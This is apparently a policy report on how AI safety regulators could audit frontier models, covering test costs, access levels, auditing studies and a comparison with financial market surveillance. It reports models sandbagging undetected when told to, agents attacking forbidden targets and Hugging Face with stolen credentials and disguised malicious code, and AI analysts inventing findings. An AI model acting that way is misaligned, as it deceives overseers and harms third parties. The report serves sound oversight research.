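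Some dangerous behavior may not appear in tests at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and avoid detection, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The tests gave no evidence that Astra would do this without instructions. But if a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, f would be zero in the agency's sample and higher in ordinary use. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI is studying whether models can tell when they are being tested.

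A test's design can matter more than how many times it is run. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. AISI then put Astra in a different simulation and found that it carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI could have rerun its test many times without discovering this. AISI found it with a small fraction of OpenAI's resources, which is good evidence that a smaller body can catch what a developer's tests miss.

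### Many copies of older models

Brundage argues that many copies of older models can check a new one cheaply. If so, an agency might keep up even with weaker models. It could also run one older model thousands or millions of times on the same question, or let it reason for much longer. Brundage adds that a model trained specifically to detect deception might do so better than a more capable general model.

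His argument depends on a sizable share of the world's computing power going to this work. Nothing guarantees this, and the developer can run many copies too, including copies of its new model. Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and 12 percent of the portion used for research carried out by AI. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

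Older models also need more computing power to reach the same result when they run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches dangers from advanced AI, estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that to match a larger model, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much when it runs. With a hundredth of the training, it needs about 630 times as much. The smaller model needs even more on long and difficult tasks, where larger models gain more from each token. An agency can therefore compensate for a small lag by running its model longer, but this would soon become unaffordable with a model two generations old.

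Many copies of a weaker model are most useful for attacking safeguards, where one success is enough. They help much less with judging a safety argument, because they may all share a blind spot.

### What an agency can afford

At $20 per million output tokens, $1 million buys 50 billion tokens. The number of tokens a test needs varies widely. Models solved around 8 percent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. With fewer than 30 million, no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

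| Use of 50 billion tokens | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each | 20,000 |
| "The Last Ones" at 30 million | About 1,670 |
| The hardest narrow cyber tasks at 50 million | 1,000 |
| Rebuilding a large program at 1 billion | 50 |

The real numbers would usually be somewhat higher, because models also read tokens and developers charge less for those.

Such tests quickly become expensive when the event is rare. An agency would need about 3,000 attempts at "The Last Ones" to have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 attempts. Those attempts would cost $1.8 million, or 18 percent of CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. If the event happened once in 10,000 attempts, the tests would cost $18 million, nearly twice the appropriation.

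In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. At the alignment study's cost of $4 an hour per agent, running that many for a year would cost about $1.05 billion. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 285 agents for a year, and AISI's £66 million for about 2,500, with nothing left for staff. If 12 percent of Anthropic's agents worked on safety, there would be 3,600 of them, more than AISI's whole budget would cover. These comparisons are rough, because Anthropic's agents may do cheaper or more expensive work than those in the study, and the company doesn't pay retail prices for its own models.

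Developers also have far more hardware than regulators. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. An agency would pay about $26 million to rent 1 percent of that number for a year, assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour.

Agencies can save money by choosing which tests to repeat. AISI's free tool, optstop, stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. In AISI's *Optimal stopping*, optstop cut the number of planned runs on public benchmarks by 57 to 97 percent without changing the estimated scores. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for. The savings will therefore probably be smaller in some of the most important safety tests.

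The same limit applies to shorter benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that produced almost the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing power. Another project cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. These smaller tests are good enough for comparing models, but they won't reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses.

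### Falling prices and longer tests

OpenAI's price per million output tokens fell from $60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The price of a fixed level of performance seems to have fallen faster, because small new models can often do what only large ones could do before. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. An agency that repeats last year's tests can expect to pay much less for them.

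It is harder to say whether useful tests of new models are getting cheaper. MIRI's paper reports falling evaluation costs, while Hugging Face argues that costs rise as models use more computing power on each answer. If the price of a token falls to a sixth, but a proper test needs 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the test costs over three times as much. AISI notes that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

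Better models sometimes use fewer tokens, which lowers the cost of testing them. OpenAI reports that Astra turned known browser flaws into working attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. Test costs can still rise, because any particular task tends to get cheaper while the hardest task a model can do gets longer. A regulator has to pay for both kinds of test and should base its budget on the cost of the hardest ones.

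### Public supercomputers

Governments also own computers that regulators may be able to use without paying commercial prices. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives American researchers computing time and is open to federal agencies as well as universities. Britain promised AISI priority access to its AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The EU's joint supercomputing program accepts applications from public bodies, so the AI Office could in principle use its machines.

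These computers are large for public computers. Isambard-AI has 5,448 AI chips, and JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000. That is less than a quarter of the number OpenAI used to train Astra, and many scientific projects share JUPITER. A regulator would normally have to apply for time on these machines, which is inconvenient if a developer gives it a new model two weeks before release.

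A regulator can't run Claude or ChatGPT on a public supercomputer, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights. It can run open-weight models there in large numbers, without sending confidential files to another company. But on cyber tasks, open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models.

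## Getting access to models, data and internal results

An agency can analyze only the information it has. More computing power would let AISI run more tests on a model, but AISI still wouldn't know what data the model learned from, what OpenAI's own tests found or which models OpenAI uses only inside the company. AI labor could still help if extensive analysis can make up for missing evidence. Several experiments since 2025 have come close to testing whether it can.

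### What each kind of access can show

Researchers usually describe access with three terms. With black-box access, an analyst can send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, she can also retrain the model and examine its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer). Grey-box access falls between the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators also need information about the model and enough time to test it. The table divides access into finer levels, starting with what every customer has.

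| What the analyst can reach | What she can establish | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Whether customers can get harmful help from it | How capable it is when it doesn't refuse |
| The model without its safeguards | What someone who got past every safeguard could do with it | Whether it fails a task through inability or is holding back |
| Its reasoning traces, the working text it writes before answering | Whether that text mentions refusing, cheating or hiding something | Anything the model did not write down |
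| Its weights | Whether internal signals suggest a hidden aim, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | Where the behavior came from |
| Its training data | Which examples probably taught it the behavior | What it does in daily use |
| Internal test results and use logs | Whether the developer left out bad results, and what the model did in practice | Why staff chose certain tests or ignored a warning |
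| Interviews with staff | How the developer made its decisions and compiled its records | Whether the answers are true, unless records confirm them |

An agency may get some of these without the ones above them. It might see a company's logs, for example, but never its weights.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) shows why access matters after an incident. In its hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data. The financial firm can search its logs and the documents the assistant consulted. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers and has to infer the cause, perhaps by experimenting on a substitute model. AI could help the regulator collect thousands more answers, but they won't reveal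 the cause if poisoned training data and a corrupted document would produce the same ones. If the company has updated the model since the incident, the regulator may be unable to reproduce the behavior.

AI labor is more useful when the main shortage is time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organization, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Agents working in parallel can run many more tests in a week than people can. But developers limit how many questions an ordinary customer may send, so the agency would also need a higher limit.

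### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well auditors work by training a flaw into a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without the model's weights or training data. This suggests that access mattered, but a single team could also have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky.

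Anthropic gave AI agents the same challenge in July 2025. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help researchers read a model's internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. When it failed, it had often become fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The extra AI labor helped, but these agents already had deep access, and the data search and interpretability tools were key to their success. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this challenge, so they may do worse on others.

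The combined result was lower than one might expect. If each attempt has a 13 percent chance of being correct and the attempts are independent, four attempts have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. Anthropic ran many more than four agents, so either their mistakes were similar or the system sometimes failed to pick the right answer when an agent had found it.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

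| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Results of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

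The three best methods used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same methods, it succeeded about 35 percent of the time. The additional AI labor therefore raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points without deeper access to the model. These methods still require controls that a public chatbot may not offer, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's answer.

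Access to the weights helped much less. On the easiest group of models, tools that used the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by three to four points. This was partly because the agent used evidence badly. One model had a hidden habit of faking solutions to programming problems, and a tool found internal signals connected with such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit.

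These results contradict Anthropic's earlier finding less than they seem to, because the agents in *AuditBench* could not search the training data. The hardest models also show the limits of extra labor. Across all the tools, agents succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing it. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows whether a dangerous flaw in a future frontier model would be more like the easy cases or the hard ones.

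*How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted medical biases, helps explain the difference. Black-box auditing worked much better on models that often stated their bias (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who can only ask questions depends heavily on how much the model's answers disclose.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and two other organizations, tested a more dangerous kind of concealment called sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. For the first 160 person-hours, the team could question the models and read internal signals but not train them. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

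The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team caught the sandbagger it had missed earlier, but it still judged only two of the five models correctly, because training also improved some harmless ones. This second round doesn't isolate the effect of access, since the team had already spent weeks on the same models. But the training example did reveal abilities that the team's prompts had not. For a safety agency, learning what a model can do may matter more than proving that it hid the ability, and learning this would require permission to retrain the model.

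Auditors do much better when a model does not try to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person at Anthropic working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. AI labor can make up for some missing access if a flaw shows up in a model's answers, but the evidence that it can do so for a well-hidden flaw is poor.

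### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave outsiders a chance to investigate a real case. OpenAI admitted two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization. They worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what they received:

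- 1.2 million entries from an unauthorized message board the agents had created, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, with their raw reasoning traces
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analyzing the data.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Three people could not have read the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, but even if they averaged only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, slightly more than a year's work for 40 analysts. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have read all the transcripts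 once in under four minutes.

The investigators used large groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents to find patterns and select excerpts for people to read. They reconstructed how the attacking agents had organized themselves and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

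But the AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too worrying. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check properly. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

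The investigators also had to trust a model with a possible connection to the case, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. This is another reason for a regulator to use a different company's model, if the developer allows it.

METR's best check on the evidence required little labor. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the board but didn't attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the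 agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. An agency could use the same method to test whether a developer's records are complete, since a developer hiding something would have to alter both sets of records consistently.

More AI labor would not have answered most of the questions METR left open. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and its agreement with the investigators limited them to seven questions. They did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off researchers' access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should try to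 trace such behavior to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that the report notes any important removals. But METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during drafting. In an online discussion of the report, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and argued for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If companies refused, the reader wanted the law to compel them to grant access after sufficiently serious incidents.

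METR's team was at OpenAI 16 days after the attack it studied ended. The US government did not learn of a June 2026 event involving a Medicare portal until September, at least nine weeks later. AI labor would not have shortened that wait if the evidence was in a company's private logs. By the time an agency hears of such an event, the company may also have changed the model or deleted records that would explain what happened.

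### What regulators can demand

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models. A request for information under Article 91 must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention weights by name, so a developer might contest a request for them.

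The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Some accounts date them to Monday 24 August, which seems more likely for official letters than Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August. In one group of requests, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

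AI labor could help the Office compare the training summaries of 30 companies with the legal requirements, a task limited mostly by the labor available. It could also search long replies about security for gaps and contradictions. But a consistent reply can still be false, and officials may need an Article 92 evaluation to find out. Fines for misleading answers give developers a reason to be honest if they could be caught.

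According to Mondaq, the Office can also inspect premises and interview people about certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. A chatbot such as ChatGPT would be one example.

American states mainly require developers to report on themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's transparency act, SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act as the laws stood in January 2026.

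| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Independent check of what developers report | No | No |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states get summaries of risks without the underlying test data. AI could point out what changed from one quarter's summary to the next, but neither state could use it to rerun a test without that data. The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than the wait in the Medicare case, but they would help only if the law covered the event and the developer recognized it as an incident.

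The voluntary agreements that AISI and CAISI rely on can provide deeper access than a law requires, and a company may share sensitive material more willingly with a body that cannot fine it. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders rarely see the terms of such agreements. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

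Legal rules can also leave unclear how much access evaluators need. The EU's code of practice tells developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to a model that poses little systemic risk, while a very large jump in ability could justify white-box access and comprehensive information. This seems a sensible starting point, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation. If the developer makes that judgment, it also decides how closely outsiders can check its model.

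### Models that never leave the company

An agency that tests only products would have missed most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. About 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Developers may give such models fewer safeguards than their products, and may let them change code or start training runs. Outsiders also have fewer ways to notice problems with these models, because no customers use them.

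The laws only partly cover internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper interpret the AI Act as applying when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, but the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. It may be hard to tell whether a model that writes a company's software every day still exists solely for research. The code of practice requires a detailed report when a developer puts a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is the developer's general safety framework, which contains much less information about that model.

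The California and New York laws explicitly address internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that both leave important terms undefined, including what counts as using a model "extensively." The laws also don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between regular reports. This is a serious gap because a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, without a release that would alert a regulator.

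The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let officials request code, training data and weights. But the government could enforce the rules only when a company released a system to outsiders, and officials would have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

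An agency could begin with a confidential list of the most capable models each developer uses internally, what those models are allowed to do and when they last changed significantly. AI could track the entries and compare them with incident reports. The list's accuracy would still depend on developers' honesty, but a specific entry would be easier to prove false than a vague assurance that internal use is safe.

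### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an evaluator work out its size and design. Evaluators who study a model's safety filters may learn how to get around them. Someone who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

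An agency that held every leading developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for foreign spies and criminal hackers, and the more access it had, the more damaging a break-in would be.

Having analysts work securely on the developer's premises addresses much of this objection. An analyst can use a temporary account that opens only the files she needs, while the system records what she does. The developer can also give her tools for examining or modifying the model that don't let her copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use on-site document rooms, escorts and confidentiality agreements. METR's investigation shows that a developer can give outsiders more than a thousand raw transcripts under controlled conditions, even during a crisis.

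An agency working on-site may have to use the developer's computers and AI models. If the developer controls how much analysis the agency can run, it can slow the work down without refusing access. METR depended on OpenAI to raise its processing limits and to turn off safeguards that were interfering with the analysis of hacking transcripts. OpenAI did both, but a less cooperative company might not. An agreement should therefore specify computing power, time and the right to bring outside models, as well as which files the agency may see.

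AI could also help outsiders learn from data that a developer will not show them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, an agency's system could search a developer's logs for signs of sabotage and report only the number of cases. The agency would have to test the system on records with known problems and make sure that the developer had not altered the system or removed records beforehand. In METR's experience, people had trouble noticing the AI's mistakes even when they could read the transcripts, so people who saw only its summary would be even less likely to notice them.

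Developers also object that visits take up staff time. This is a real burden, particularly for smaller companies. An agency can reduce it by agreeing with the developer in advance on standard procedures and a single contact person. AI analysis can reduce it further by narrowing the agency's questions to those that only the developer's staff can answer.

### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to ANI. (AI-assisted auditors may also gain access under new laws on private audits.)

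Evaluators who stayed at the company would avoid some of the limits that METR faced. They could examine internal models before an incident and preserve evidence soon after one. They would also know the company's records well enough to notice when something was missing. With AI labor, a few evaluators could monitor logs continuously. Brundage and colleagues consider continuous monitoring important because an audit can become outdated within days or weeks.

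Even so, evaluators could not fully protect the public against a developer determined to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that the two highest are not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Evaluators who stay for years may also become too friendly with the company, so they would need to rotate and have income that it doesn't control.

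The September 2026 pledges are voluntary, and an evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI might not work for a government. A3 or CAISSI would benefit directly only if the terms allowed evaluators to report their findings to regulators, including those the company would prefer to keep private.

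## How far financial regulators kept up with high-frequency traders

Financial regulators faced a similar problem in the 2000s, when some of the firms they oversaw began to trade faster than any person could follow, using better computers and data than the regulators had.

High-frequency traders use computers to place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. Some offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earn the difference. Others look for a price that has changed in one market but not yet in another. Each trade earns very little, so these firms make enormous numbers of them. A firm that reacts a few microseconds late may earn nothing. The firms cancel most of their orders before anyone accepts them, so a list of completed trades leaves out most of what they do.

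### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. During the Flash Crash, as it became known, some shares in large companies traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

Two American agencies investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, or contracts to trade something later at an agreed price. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The final report came 147 days after the crash.

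It traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, put their value at over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor's algorithm sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. Other traders spread the fall to the stock market within minutes.

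The investigation was slow partly because no regulator had a complete record of orders across all the markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older sources of trading data. For decades, brokers used paper forms called blue sheets to answer questions about trades, until an electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s. Separate systems later recorded orders for Nasdaq shares and for options. To combine these sources, staff had to convert the data to a common format and then match orders using details that the sources shared, but some sources had no such details in common.

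The public record of prices did not help much either, because it showed only the best prices for buying and selling a share on each exchange. Investigators also needed the orders waiting at worse prices to see when the buyers had disappeared.

AI labor could have sped up the translation and perhaps some of the matching, but it could not have recovered orders missing from the records. Staff also had to interview traders (ThinkAdvisor, *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report*, 2010), so better data would have removed only part of the delay.

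### Buying a system from a trader

To get better data quickly, the SEC bought a working system. The Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) began operating in 2013. It runs in the cloud and is based on software from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, according to FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system*. The press reported at the time that it cost about $2.5 million a year.

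The SEC's MIDAS system collects about a billion records a day from the detailed data feeds of 13 stock exchanges (SEC, *MIDAS*, 2024). The records include orders that traders changed or canceled, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. SEC staff can analyze 100 billion records at once, enough to study thousands of stocks over several months. Before MIDAS, only the most sophisticated trading firms normally used these feeds.

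The purchase gave the SEC much of the market data that the traders saw within three years of the crash. But the feeds don't identify who placed the orders, so the SEC can use MIDAS to find a suspicious pattern but not to tell who caused it.

The SEC had also bought its data from a firm it regulated, a conflict of interest that WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* pointed out. The SEC (2017) announced plans to give Tradeworx another contract without competition. MayStreet, a data company, took over in November 2019 after buying the business that supported MIDAS, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Contracts MayStreet to Provide Market Data for MIDAS*. An AI regulator that buys its analytic tools from a developer would have the same conflict of interest, and might also find it difficult to change suppliers.

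It is hard to tell whether MIDAS made investigations faster. Share prices swung violently when the American market opened on 24 August 2015, and SEC staff published their analysis that December, about four months later. The Flash Crash report had taken only slightly longer. The staff may have felt less urgency the second time, but even with the data, they did not have an explanation within days.

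### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a much larger system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It tracks each order from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled, including any transfers between markets. Exchanges and brokers report to it.

The SEC did not approve the plan for building the Consolidated Audit Trail until 2016. The exchanges chose Thesys, a company related to Tradeworx, to build it, but dismissed Thesys in early 2019 after it missed deadlines, and a FINRA subsidiary took over. The exchanges declared the system fully implemented in July 2024, 12 years after the SEC ordered it and 14 years after the 2010 flash crash.

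The system also cost much more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to take in around 14.6 trillion records a year and cost about $55.8 million a year to run. It received 154 trillion records in 2024, and its original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. That budget was more than four times the SEC's estimate, although the cost per record was less than half what the estimate implied. Much of the growth in records came from options, where the typical number of price quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Building the system had already cost more than $500 million, according to Mondaq's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*.

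Trading firms went to court over the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the SEC's funding rules as arbitrary (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The rules let exchanges pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the budget, and the SEC had relied on outdated economic analysis (Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*). The SEC then adopted a two-year arrangement that splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Market participants sued again in March 2026. A separate case in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

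Privacy objections have weakened the system. The original plan included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers, but between 2020 and 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove them all. Regulators therefore still use the electronic blue sheets to help identify the people behind suspicious orders.

Cost cuts, including shorter storage and less processing, reduced the system's 2026 budget to about $156 million. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the system from its 29 owners and pay for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC recovers such money through fees on the exchanges, which will probably pass them on to brokers and their customers. Under the proposal, firms would report substantially the same information as before. The SEC still considers the system necessary, although in a review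 earlier in the year it asked whether the benefits justified the design and cost.

### Years between conduct and charge

Regulators were still building these systems when they brought their first manipulation cases against algorithmic traders. The table gives the time from the end of the conduct or, in Sarao's case, from the crash, to the first public charge.

| | Conduct | First public charge | Delay |
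|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Coscia and Panther Energy Trading | August to October 2011 | July 2013 | 21 months |
| Athena Capital Research | June to December 2009 | October 2014 | Nearly five years |
| Navinder Sarao | Several years, including 6 May 2010 | April 2015 | Nearly five years |

Coscia's program placed large orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to move. It then profited through small orders on the other side of the market. This practice is called spoofing. The CFTC and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him in July 2013. An American jury convicted him in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

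Records from Chicago's futures exchange were powerful evidence against Coscia, showing that traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. But honest traders also cancel orders constantly, so prosecutors had to show that he never intended the large orders to be filled. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to work "like a decoy." Faster data analysis could have found the pattern sooner, but prosecutors would still have needed a witness to explain it.

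Athena, a high-frequency trading firm, placed bursts of orders in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months to move closing prices. The SEC called its case against Athena its first for manipulation by a high-frequency trading firm. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing.

Sarao's case casts the most doubt on the official account of the Flash Crash. He traded from his parents' house in west London, and prosecutors alleged that on 6 May his fake orders at times made up at least a fifth of all E-Mini orders to sell. Investigators spent months with the data from that afternoon but apparently did not ask whether someone was spoofing, and the joint report of September 2010 did not mention him. An outside trader who had studied the market data later tipped off the CFTC. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, although specialists still disagree about how much he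 contributed to the crash.

These delays include time for legal work as well as detection, and three cases are too few to tell whether enforcement later became faster. But the cases suggest that an agency can have the necessary records for years before recognizing an offense in them.

### Source code and message data

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, partly to learn more about automated trading. The rule would have required firms to keep the source code of their trading algorithms in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. Traders objected that the code was their most valuable secret and might not be safe on government computers. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, who later led the agency, also opposed giving officials the code without a subpoena.

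A revised version in 2016 would have required the commissioners to approve each request, but critics still objected. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and later adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading.

The FCA learned a great deal about high-frequency traders without seeing their code. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) used message data from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only orders that changed the market. Message data also include failed attempts, such as an order to buy shares that another firm bought a moment earlier, so researchers can see who lost a race to trade as well as who won it.

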